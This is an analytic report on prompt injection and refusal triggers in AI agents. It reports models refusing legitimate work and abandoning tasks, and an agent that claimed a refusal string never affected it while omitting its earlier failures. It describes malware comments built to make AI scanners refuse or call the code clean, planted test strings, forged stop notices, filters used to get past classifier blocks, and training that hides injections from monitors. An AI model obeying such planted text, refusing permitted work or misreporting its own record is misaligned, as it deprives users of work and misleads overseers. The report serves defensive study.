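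Evidence from commercial models is less direct, because their developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without defence training. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5 completed 80.4% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 79.7% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 0.2% of cases. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding figures were 92.8%, 90.6% and 2.3%. These results show that a model can resist standard attacks and still work well as an agent, but they do not isolate the effect of training. OpenAI's resistance figure for Astra does not show whether that model still works well, because it does not measure completed tasks.

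Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against prompt injection, raising its score on an internal injection test from 0.44 to 1.00. Its score on a separate test of needless refusals barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, and its science and maths scores also held steady. In chat, however, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These declines were modest, but the tests did not include long agent tasks.

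### When the agent should follow instructions it finds

An agent could do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, because few AgentDojo tasks require following one. Real tasks often do, for example when a checkout page has an instruction to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that each include at least one such helpful instruction.

Without an attack, the large Meta-SecAlign model completed 55% of the benchmark's tasks, about as many as an undefended GPT-4o (53%). Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 9% of the time. The Llama model it came from completed 10% of the tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the training affected the model's ability to complete them. The SecPO study gives a cleaner comparison on the same benchmark, where Qwen completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after SecPO training.

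Other defences did much worse on AgentDyn. With either of two filters that check tool results for injections, agents completed at most 12% of tasks, because the filters could not tell helpful instructions from attacks. With CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside data, agents completed none. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt takes fewer resources, and *INFUSE* found it the most effective single measure it tested, but its effect on the number of tasks completed varied between models.

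### Finishing the task and telling the user

If the bug report in the online shop repair contains an instruction to stop, the developer wants the agent to ignore it, finish the repair and mention what it found. SecPO and SecOPD train the agent to ignore the instruction and finish the repair, but they discourage it from reporting the instruction, because a model that responds exactly as if the injection were absent cannot mention it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their model's private reasoning never mentions the injection, and that this could hinder monitors that look for attacks there. The developer would get a working order system but might never learn that someone had tampered with the issue tracker.

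This kind of training also depends on the program labelling untrusted text. The program can label text by its source, because it knows which text a tool returned. Li and Zhao object that developers would first have to know which text is hostile, but labelling by source doesn't require that. A harder problem is that one tool can return text from several people. The shop's issue tracker may contain both a colleague's genuine request to leave the payment module alone until Friday and a stranger's order to abandon the repair.

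Training against prompt injection should make an agent less likely to obey an order to stop inserted in the data, since that order is another instruction of the kind it is trained to ignore. The benchmarks do not measure this directly, because they mostly count an attack as successful when the agent carries out an additional task for the attacker. They are even less informative about false alerts that contain no order, because models trained this way are still supposed to use facts from the data.

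## Why can one blocked turn stop the rest of a long session?

Resending the same request usually works after a network error but seldom after a classifier block, because the request still contains the text that caused the block. A single false positive can therefore stop a long session until someone edits or discards the history.

### Checking the same text again

Suppose Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks step 24 of the online shop repair because the bug report contains attack code. The developer sees only a notice about cyber harm and types a request to carry on with the order system. The program adds this request to the context and sends everything again, including the bug report. Because the attack code is still there, the classifier will probably block the new request too, and would probably do so even if the developer had asked about something unrelated, such as the weather.

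Anthropic tells developers to reset the context after a block by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it, or by clearing the history. It warns that if they don't, the refusals will continue. Its sample code clears the history, which is the simplest option. In the shop repair, this would discard the record of 23 steps, although the two edited files would remain on disk.

Removing a single turn saves more of the work, but the developer has to know which turn to remove. If the block comes as soon as the bug report enters the context, the newest item is the most likely cause. But the score might not pass the threshold until step 30, when the agent's own test code adds to the attack code in the report. If the program then deletes only the newest turn, the report stays in the context and can contribute to another block.

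According to Anthropic's list of Claude Code errors, the program retries temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, up to ten times. If a filter stops the model's output early in the response, the program tries once more, which may work because the model can word its second answer differently. But if an organisation's own policy check denies a request, Claude Code does not resend it to any model, because the objection is to the content of the request.

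*Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026), an unofficial collection of user reports, includes cases where one mistaken block led to blocks on every later message. A companion page, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, adds that even "hi" could fail. These sources are weak, but the pattern they describe is what would happen if the classifier reread the same history on every turn.

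In another report, the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user says every action was blocked after they switched to a new model, though their software project had run for weeks on the previous one. Something in the project's files or history might have set off the new model's classifier each time, but a fault in the service would have looked the same to the user.

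### An hour on the fallback model

If a fallback model is configured, a blocked turn need not stop the session, but a different model may do the rest of the work. When a conversation falls back, Anthropic records which model answered, and later requests in the conversation that allow a fallback go straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves the customer from paying at every turn for an attempt that the classifier would predictably block.

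Anthropic keeps the record for about an hour and uses it only within the customer's organisation. The record contains the fallback model's name and a hash of the conversation's prefix (its earlier part). A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the code. Editing an early message should therefore break the link to the fallback model, although Anthropic does not discuss this case. Anthropic warns that sticky routing is not guaranteed, so a program must be ready for the original model to run again at any time.

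In the shop repair, the fallback model would answer at step 24 and then probably do the remaining steps, including those that have nothing to do with the bug report. This is usually better than stopping, but a saboteur would have caused a less capable model to do the rest of the job. If the repair took longer than an hour, Anthropic's system might try the original model again. The report would still be in the context, so the classifier would probably block the request and the fallback model would take over again.

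A developer can easily miss the change. The response in which the fallback happens contains a marker where one model takes over from the other, but later responses have no marker because no model declined on those turns. To detect the switch from those later responses, the program has to check the model name in each one or look in the usage record.

Sticky routing also does not cover every model call an agent makes. A tool may start a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the job. The main agent's fallback setting does not apply to calls made inside a tool, so Anthropic advises developers to give subagents their own fallback setting. Otherwise, a single turn can produce several refusals, one from the main agent and more from its subagents.

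### How the risk adds up

Even a small chance of a false positive matters if a session involves many checks. Let *p* be the chance that a check wrongly blocks a request. The chance that one check passes is 1 − *p*, and if the checks are independent, the chance that *n* checks all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one block is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 500, the chance that at least one of the checks results in a block is about 39%.

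The formula assumes that each check is independent, but an agent's classifier mostly rereads text it has already checked. Two hypothetical classifiers show how much this matters. Each blocks one request in 1,000 on average, and every session has 500 requests.

- The first blocks requests at random. About 39% of sessions have at least one block, usually only one or two, and a retry nearly always works.
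- The second reacts only to a particular text, which is present from the start in one session in 1,000. It blocks all 500 requests in that session and none in the others, so only 0.1% of sessions are affected, but retrying never helps them.

A provider that published only the share of requests blocked would report 0.1% for both.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) provides incidental evidence on this point. The study looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, by repeatedly asking Claude Fable 5.1 to complete short sentences with a long number and the name of a fruit. The prompts had nothing to do with security, but many were refused under the "cyber" category. One prompt failed in all eight attempts, while a rewording that asked for the same number succeeded all 936 times. In the main run, the classifier blocked 44% of 8,840 requests. It blocked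 none of the 2,304 requests that presented the same digits in a different layout.

Such contrasts would be practically impossible if every request had the same independent chance of being blocked. But the classifier blocked some combinations of sentence and number on some attempts and allowed them on others. Each request began with a different identification code, which may have decided borderline cases. Four other Claude models, including two with their own safety classifiers, blocked none of these prompts, which is some support for switching models after a block.

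For an agent, the number of new passages may therefore matter more than the number of checks. Suppose the bug report has a 2% chance of causing a block when the classifier first reads it at step 24, and the repair runs to step 40. The classifier then checks the report 17 times. The chance of a block during the repair stays at 2% if the verdict depends only on the report, but rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%, if changes in the surrounding text make each check independent. The true figure for a borderline passage is probably between the two, but nobody seems to have measured it in real agent sessions.

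The same formula gives the chance that an agent opens at least one page containing text meant to stop it. If 0.1% of pages contain such text and the agent opens 300 pages at random, the chance is about 26%. The ordinary web is probably safer than this. Khodayari and colleagues' totals imply about one confirmed injection, of any kind, for every 78,000 addresses. At that rate, the chance over 300 pages is about 0.4%, although their search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

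An agent that opens a planted page may also ignore it. If each such page stopped the agent 8% of the time, the highest compliance rate in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, the 26% would fall to about 2%. But agents do not choose pages at random. An agent that reads 300 pages from one site will meet the same notice repeatedly if the owner has put it on every page. A saboteur who wants to stop the shop's agent will post on the shop's issue tracker, so the average for the whole web is a poor guide to the risk there.

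### Where a trigger can survive

Closing the program may not remove the trigger, because coding agents often save their sessions and resuming one restores the old context. This risk follows from Anthropic's advice on resetting the context. For example, a reserved test string of the kind Olejnik describes would stop the resumed session every time. Even in a new session, the agent can encounter the trigger again if it opens the same bug report, just as a blocker document keeps affecting a question-answering system until someone removes it from the collection.

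Memory can make an agent keep refusing in unrelated conversations. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* demonstrated this in 2024 with ChatGPT, which could save facts about a user and load them into later chats. A planted document got ChatGPT to save a false preference about how the user wanted it to answer. ChatGPT then replied to every question with the same notice of a temporary outage, even in new chats, until the user found and deleted the memory. The main warning was a small message that the memory had changed.

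The demonstration is two years old, and the model in it was following a stored preference rather than being blocked by a classifier. But Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant may treat planted memories as the user's own preferences and let them influence its future answers. Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, so a saved note containing attack code could in principle make them block one conversation after another, though there seems to be no published case of this.

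Summarizing the conversation might also remove the trigger. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's apps can automatically replace its earlier parts with a summary, for paying users who have code execution turned on. A classifier is probably less likely to flag a sentence saying that the bug report contained an exploit than the exploit itself, and Desyatirikov's results show that rewording can make a large difference.

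A forged notice might survive a summary better than attack code would. A good summary keeps any restrictions on the work, so it might record that the shop's owner has forbidden changes to the payment code but omit that this claim came from a stranger on the issue tracker. The agent would then have less reason to doubt the notice than when it first read it. Summarising can also fail altogether, because the model that writes the summary has to read the trigger first. These are inferences from how summaries work, and nobody seems to have tested them.

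There is partial evidence that refusals can pass from one component to another. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents that answer questions with the help of a search tool. When a question had no answer in the tool's collection, the tool normally returned irrelevant passages, but in one condition it returned a refusal. Three agents, built on two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, then declined to answer 84% of these questions, up from 24%. An instruction in the prompt raised the share only to 32%.

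The tool's refusal had little effect on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. It raised their rate of declining from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the instruction in the prompt raised it to 17%. Declining was the right response in this experiment, since the questions had no answer, and nobody had planted a trigger. But a mistaken refusal from a subagent would enter the main agent's context in much the same way. If the shop's agent sent a subagent to read the issue tracker, and the subagent reported that it could not help with an attack, some models might abandon the repair without seeing the bug report.

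### Whether one refusal leads to more

A model's own refusal also stays in the context and could influence its later answers. The repeated refusals in Li and Zhao's tests do not show whether this happens, because the tasks themselves may have caused those refusals.

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) argues that refusals can build up over a conversation. Lee studies an 86-turn conversation in Korean with one unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly said it could not analyse its own provider or the provider's internal policies. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in psychology, where people or animals stop trying after experiences they could not control.

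Lee describes the tendency to refuse as a value between 0 and 1, given by the formula σ(β(A − C)). A is the pressure of the model's safety rules, C is its competence at the task, and β sets how sharply the value changes with the difference between them. Lee infers A and C from the conversation and the model's responses instead of measuring them separately, so the formula restates the pattern in mathematical terms and the same conversations can't show it to be wrong.

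The conversation is also poor evidence that earlier refusals cause later ones. Lee chose material in which a first refusal had already developed into a stable pattern, and deliberately put the model under pressure by pointing out contradictions in its answers. The refusals also depended closely on the subject, so a fixed rule against discussing the provider could produce the same pattern at turn 1 as at turn 86. Lee presents the work as a method for studying long conversations and leaves others to find out how common the behaviour is.

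A better test gives a model the same request with and without the earlier conversation. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, in Codex, using 50 tasks based on known software vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent had to find and explain a flaw, then demonstrate it, then write an exploit. In one condition, each phase started with an empty context. In the other, the researchers resumed the same Codex session, so the agent kept its earlier work.

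| Phase and context | Model refusals | Stops by the provider's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, fresh | 0 | 13 |
| Demonstration, carried over | 1 | 8 |
| Exploit, fresh | 1 | 30 |
| Exploit, carried over | 5 | 27 |

Neither condition produced any refusals in the first phase. The agent stopped 44 times with a fresh context and 41 times with the earlier work carried over, so the longer history did not make it stop more often overall. However, with the earlier work carried over, the model itself refused six times instead of once, and the filter stopped it 35 times instead of 43. With one run of 50 tasks, either difference could be due to chance. The requests were also about security from the start, so the results might differ for a harmless repair that becomes blocked because of someone else's text.

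Conversations with people give more direct evidence that a model can recover from a refusal. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. They listed the harmless information each user needed and counted how much of it the model supplied.

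After the first request, the models supplied between 11% and 38% of the information. They eventually supplied between 37% and 75% when the simulated user explained the harmless purpose, and between 15% and 50% when the user only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 20% after the first request, and eventually 50% with an explanation or 29% without one. These percentages count everything a model supplied at any turn, so in both kinds of conversation they could rise but not fall.

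A model that refuses at first therefore does not usually keep refusing once it gets new information. This helps less when an agent works alone, because a program that automatically asks for another approach, as in Li and Zhao's tests, adds no information about the purpose of the task. The shop's developer could explain that the attack code came from a customer's bug report, but only after noticing that the agent had stopped. Explanations also made the models' answers more harmful on average, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale.

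### Whether a long context itself causes refusals

The length of a context might affect refusals even if none of the text is alarming. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful requests, such as committing fraud, and simulated tools for carrying them out. They added up to 200,000 random tokens after each task description and measured how often the agents refused.

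Padding raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, according to the paper's abstract, though the results section reports only that it halved. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was fairly stable until the context approached the model's maximum length, then rose.

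These figures concern harmful requests in artificially padded contexts. They do not measure how often an agent abandons a legitimate task, or whether planted text becomes more effective in a long session. GPT-4.1-nano's increase in refusals was partly an improvement, because it should have refused these requests from the start.

The longer contexts also made the agents less competent. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. A model that has lost track of the task may say that it cannot help. They also reached most of the models through an outside service, so they could not rule out the effect of additional safety filters.

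No study seems to have repeated this test on the newest models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers 15 models and contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, but it examines whether models recognise a harmful request whose parts are scattered through the context, which is a different problem.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gives some evidence from harmless questions. Eliav used a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the facts from its training. Each model read part of the encyclopedia and was then asked questions that contained a false statement about an entry. It should have corrected the statement, but as the context grew, it often declined to answer. The table shows how often this happened.

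| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

All five models declined more often near the longest context they could handle, though the rate did not rise at every step. The questions differed between lengths, but Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length and found a similar overall rise. The models almost never agreed with the false statement.

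Caution about harm probably doesn't explain most of this. In a related test of fact recall, with the longest context in one format, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers were claims that it had insufficient information. A coding agent with a very long history might similarly say that it cannot find a file it read hours ago. This would look like a refusal to the developer, but there would be no trigger to remove.

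An agent's success may depend more on the number of steps than on the number of tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded at tasks of 2 to 32 interdependent steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.44. Padding the context with extra text gave a similar rate of decline, 0.40, but compressing the context made the decline steeper, at 0.69. These figures measure success, not refusals, but they suggest that an agent needs its history, so clearing a long session to remove one bad passage can make the rest of the job harder.

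## How have malware authors and website owners used refusal triggers?

In 2025 and early 2026, a line of text that Anthropic had published in its documentation could stop a Claude agent that read it. Bloggers, programmers and Wikipedia editors used the line to keep agents away. Malware authors have tried to stop AI scanners with passages about nuclear and biological weapons, which don't depend on that line.

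### Anthropic's test string

Developers need to test how their programs handle a classifier block, but the classifier might not react to a forbidden request the same way every time. Anthropic therefore documented a fixed string of words, letters and digits that made Claude's interface return a refusal. In *The Refusal String Attack*, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist compared the string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag so that people can check the programs are working.

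Frichette writes in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string could stop Claude from working wherever it appeared in the context, such as in a support ticket, a wiki page, an error log or another person's message in a shared chat. Claude would keep stopping for as long as the string stayed in the history. Someone could also put the string in their own messages to disable an automated compliance check, or use it to find out whether a service ran on Claude.

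Frichette calls this an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, because it arises when developers put untrusted text into the context. But every agent that browses the web has to take in untrusted text, and the string also stopped conversations in Anthropic's own chat app.

Some developers began to filter out the string. On 21 January 2026, Peter Steinberger added a filter to Clawdbot, a personal assistant program later renamed OpenClaw. The filter replaced the string with a harmless version before the prompt went to Claude, according to a coding session published on Traces. Steinberger wrote in a note in the code that this was to keep the string from poisoning saved conversations. The filter covered the message that started a run, but apparently not the text that tools returned later.

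### Websites and code repositories

The blogger Aphyr was getting a lot of spam written by language models, so he added the string to every page of his site. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the app paused the chat and showed a message saying that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. The string was less dependable than the documentation implied. In his tests, it worked only where the page marked it as computer code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so he expected the change to take a few days to have full effect. He does not report whether the spam decreased, and the string would not have affected spammers who used other companies' models.

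A reader asked Aphyr whether the string would also keep Claude away from code repositories, and he thought it would. In a Hacker News discussion in spring 2026, a programmer linked to a repository for the Sublime Text editor where he had added the string, though he had no idea whether it helped. Others objected that such a block not only refuses AI-written contributions but also stops people who only want an AI tool to explain the code or help them change their own copy.

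The string could stop the online shop's agent even if nobody meant to harm the shop. Suppose the payment module relies on a free library whose owner has put the string in the documentation to discourage AI-written contributions. When the agent opens the documentation to look up a function, the session ends, even though the agent was never going to contribute to the library.

The Hacker News discussion was mainly about an apparently unintentional trigger. Users reported that Claude Code disconnected, or asked for extra payment, if a project's history mentioned OpenClaw in a particular format, even when the user had typed only "hi". One user said the fault had used up their whole allowance for the session, while several others could not reproduce it. Commenters blamed a check meant to stop people from running OpenClaw on a flat-rate subscription. If they were right, a stranger's text could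 set off this billing control in much the same way as it can set off a check for harmful content. Commenters soon suggested planting such mentions in projects to sabotage people who use Claude Code.

### The agent that Wikipedia editors stopped

The best-documented use of the string was against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent then disclosed that it was built on Claude. An editor posted the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account.

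According to the agent's blog, a program started the agent on a schedule, and each run failed after opening the talk page. The logs showed usage policy violations but no ordinary errors, which suggested that the agent itself was doing something wrong. Its operator first removed Wikipedia from its goals, but the runs kept failing, probably because the saved context already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the program to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the saved context.

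Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked what the agent had been for, and the agent replied at length. Someone posted the string again, but this time the agent carried on and complained of harassment. The Wikipedian reports that the editor whom the agent accused searched the code's public history and found that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. A later post by TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, says that the string does not affect its responses, but does not mention the earlier failures or the filter.

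Much of this account comes from a language model's descriptions of its own failures, and some Wikipedia editors suspected that a person was pretending to be an agent. However, the postings were public, and the change in the code explains why the string worked once and then failed.

The agent also offered a filter to NanoClaw, the open-source program it ran on. The proposal, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), says the filter had already caught a live attack. A reviewer found that the submitted version did not work. It removed the string from a copy of the web page but returned the copy under a name that NanoClaw's software ignored, so the original page still reached the model. The operator's earlier fix must therefore have been different code. clawtom corrected the mistake the next day, but a developer who had installed the first version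 would have had no protection and no sign that anything was wrong.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer causes a refusal. A Hacker News user likewise found that Claude Opus 4.7 could continue a conversation containing the string and repeat it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation page, *Streaming refusals*, also omits the string, and Anthropic had not restored it by November. Copies on old websites should no longer stop an agent, but Anthropic's classifiers still check text from strangers, so a passage on a forbidden subject can cause a block.

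### Malware written for an AI reader

Many security teams now ask a language model to examine suspicious software, because a model can often tell what a deliberately confusing program does. This gives malware authors a reason to include text aimed at the model. In 2025, Check Point Research described an experimental piece of malware with a message telling an AI reader to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Several malware authors in 2026 seem instead to have wanted the model not to answer at all.

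In June 2026, attackers published malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, as part of a campaign called Hades. The campaign belonged to a larger family of self-spreading malware known as Shai-Hulud. Some packages were altered versions of real biology research tools, and others had names that resembled popular packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists 23 newly found package versions, in addition to 37 malicious files Socket had reported a few days earlier. Installing or using one of these packages could launch a JavaScript program that stole passwords and access keys.

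The JavaScript file began with a long comment, followed by the malicious code. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the file. This comment contained fake system instructions and material likely to violate an AI provider's policies. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes it as text about nuclear and biological weapons, and SC Media adds that it told the model to help produce them.

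Socket says the comment appears designed to disrupt AI scanners, and could cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead it to a premature verdict in a poorly built system. Socket inferred this from the code and does not report that any scanner stopped. It adds that conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does, still work.

Socket's AI scanner correctly described langchain-core-mcp, another malicious package from the campaign, but this doesn't show that the scanner could read past the comment, because the package did not include the JavaScript file that contained it. Detection of the six biology packages is more informative. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* says that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes of their publication on 8 June. The comment did not prevent that, but the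 attackers had uploaded the Python packages with a JavaScript tool, an obvious warning sign that a scanner could notice without reading the file.

The security company ESET later found the same trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a script that downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to bring in further malware. A comment in the script contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and concluded that the group expected the target to have an AI scanner. That is plausible because the group's malware checked whether common analysis tools were running in other recent attacks. But ESET does not say that the target used such a scanner or that the comment stopped one.

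Attackers seem to be trying several methods at once. ESET notes that another company, StepSecurity, found instructions in the broader Shai-Hulud campaign for the model to report the package as clean. A different package contained one sentence repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious script. ESET also suggests that attackers could steer an AI agent towards actions that need human approval and use the delay to continue the attack.

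### Testing text that asks for a refusal

The clearest evidence that such comments can work comes from JFrog, another security company. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) gave several models the same Shai-Hulud file, which opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems. Cohen reached the models through chatbots, direct connections to the provider, a coding agent and software running on a local computer.

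Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setting Cohen tried. Gemini's safeguards blocked it through the direct connection, but Gemini's chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported the planted text and the suspicious code. Whether the analysis was blocked therefore depended more on the safeguards around a model than on how well the model could recognise malware.

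In the blocked cases, Cohen saw on screen that the model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, before the safeguard replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. This is consistent with a classifier block. It also complicates the usual advice to discard partial output, because the discarded text contained the warning the security team needed.

Cohen recommends clearly marking the file as data to analyse. That may help a model that would otherwise follow instructions in the file, but it may not help with a classifier that checks the whole context for forbidden subjects. Cohen also argues that a safeguard that reads the whole file would react to the text wherever it was, though text at the top could stop a scanner that reads from top to bottom before it reached any code.

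Cohen tested one file and does not report the number of trials for each setting. The test also does not show that a real attack got past anyone's scanner. That would require the safeguard to stop the model, the surrounding program to treat the missing answer as a pass, and every other check to miss the file. Cohen specifically warns against treating a missing answer as a pass and advises using another kind of analysis on any file that causes a refusal. The planted text is itself a warning sign, since ordinary software has little reason to contain it.

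### Testing text that asks for a "safe" verdict

Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on servers around the world, tested text meant to reassure AI models rather than make them refuse. In March 2026, it found customers' scripts containing thousands of lines, in several languages, telling any AI reader that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested similar comments by adding them to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asking seven models to judge the scripts, in 18,400 requests.

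A small number of comments could help the attacker. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts when they had no comments and 67% when they had 20. But large numbers of comments often had the opposite effect, because so many assurances looked suspicious. With 1,000 comments, another cheap model detected 91% of the scripts, and one of the more capable models improved from 67% to 76%.

Cloudflare concludes that comments evade detection best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models detected 53% of those scripts on average, compared with 67% of scripts without added comments and 99% of those where comments made up more than a quarter of the file. However, the same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a longer file, and the models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18% of those over three megabytes, whatever the comments. File length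 could therefore explain much of the effect Cloudflare attributes to the share of comments.

These results do not apply to text meant to cause a refusal. An assurance that code is safe has to persuade the model, and a capable model may take it as evidence of fraud. A passage about weapons can work without persuading the model, because in Cohen's test the classifier would end the analysis even if the model recognised the passage as a trick. A more capable model may therefore be harder to fool with a false assurance but just as easy to stop with a forbidden subject.

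The two kinds of text also differ in how easy their effects are to detect. A block has a stop reason that a program can check, whereas a false "safe" verdict looks like any other verdict. Cloudflare did see some refusals by accident. At 1,000 comments, two of the more capable models sometimes refused or returned garbled text instead of a verdict. Cloudflare excluded badly formed answers from at least some of its detection rates, so those rates may be higher than a security team would get in practice.

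Cloudflare recommends removing comments from a script before the model reads it, which would also remove the Hades and UAC-0099 passages. It would not remove the message that Check Point Research found, which was in text stored by the program itself. Deleting all such text could also delete evidence of what the program does.

### Stopping a harmful agent on purpose

A website owner could use the same weakness to stop an agent that is stealing personal data or looking for security flaws. To test this, Lee, Kim and Park built KillBench (*Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, 2026), a benchmark of 55 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal details and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. They rewrote each request in ten styles known to get around a model's refusals, which gave 550 tasks. The agents worked on copies of websites built for research.

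On the second page that an agent visited, the researchers placed one of four kinds of text:

- A direct order to stop, which imitated a message from the agent's developer.
- A legal notice, which cited real laws on computer misuse and said that automated access was not allowed.
- A string of characters that a program had tuned to cause refusals in a small open model.
- A passage called AutoGuard, meant to lead the model to conclude for itself that its task was illegitimate. One model wrote candidate passages, and a program picked the one that worked best across many styles of request and several other models.

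Some agents refused a task before they reached the text, so Lee and colleagues left those cases out of the main measure. For example, if an agent refuses 40 of 100 tasks at the start, then stops at the text in 45 of the other 60, its stopping rate is 45/60, or 75%. The researchers tested Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each as an ordinary text agent, an agent that could also see the page, and an agent with a hostile system prompt telling it to ignore any such text. They also tested a version of Qwen 3.5 with its safety training removed, for a total of 13 agents.

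The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which GPT-5.2 attempted 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same texts.

| Text on the page | Harmful tasks stopped, average of 13 agents | Harmful tasks stopped, Qwen without safety training | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| Direct order | 46% | 36% | 1% |
| Legal notice | 23% | 0.2% | 2% |
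| Tuned string | 4% | 0% | 48% |

Results varied widely between models. The direct order stopped the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent in 97% of the cases that reached it, and AutoGuard stopped the Grok agent that could see the page in 98%. But Gemma's average across all four texts was only 9%. Some of the stops may have had other causes. GPT-5.2 completed only 38% of the harmful tasks even with none of these texts on the page, so it might have abandoned some of the others at that point anyway. When the ordinary agents stopped, they mentioned the AutoGuard text in their reasoning in 20% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

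The direct order worked better than earlier findings would suggest. Khodayari and colleagues, for example, measured a compliance rate of at most 8% for injections from real websites. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Most instructions on the web are plain sentences, while the order in KillBench looked like a message from a developer, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. Newer models may also resist such orders better than these four did.

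The figures are close to a best case for the defender, because every agent that reached the second page received the text. A real agent might skip that page or read only part of it. Lee and colleagues ran each test once and measured whether agents stopped, not whether they would otherwise have succeeded in doing harm.

### Why harmless agents stop too

GPT-5.2 completed 79% of the harmless tasks when the pages had no added text, but only 1% with the direct order and 2% with the legal notice. Lee and colleagues call this a denial of service. AutoGuard blocked fewer of these tasks, perhaps because it prompts the model to judge its task instead of ordering it to stop, but it still blocked most of those the agent would otherwise have completed.

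Whether this is a failure depends on what the website's owner wants. Aphyr wanted Claude to leave his blog alone whatever its purpose, so a text that stops every agent would be ideal for him. If the legal notice is genuine and the owner forbids automated access, an agent that stops is behaving properly, even if its task is harmless. But a shop that wants customers' agents to place orders needs a text that stops only thieves' agents, and none of the four did this.

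Attackers can use the same mechanism because an agent has little way to tell who wrote a text or whether the writer had any right to stop the agent. A notice on a website owner's page may be a legitimate restriction, but the same words would be sabotage in a stranger's bug report and an attempt to avoid inspection in a malware file. Security staff can also trigger a safeguard by accident when they give an agent real attack logs.

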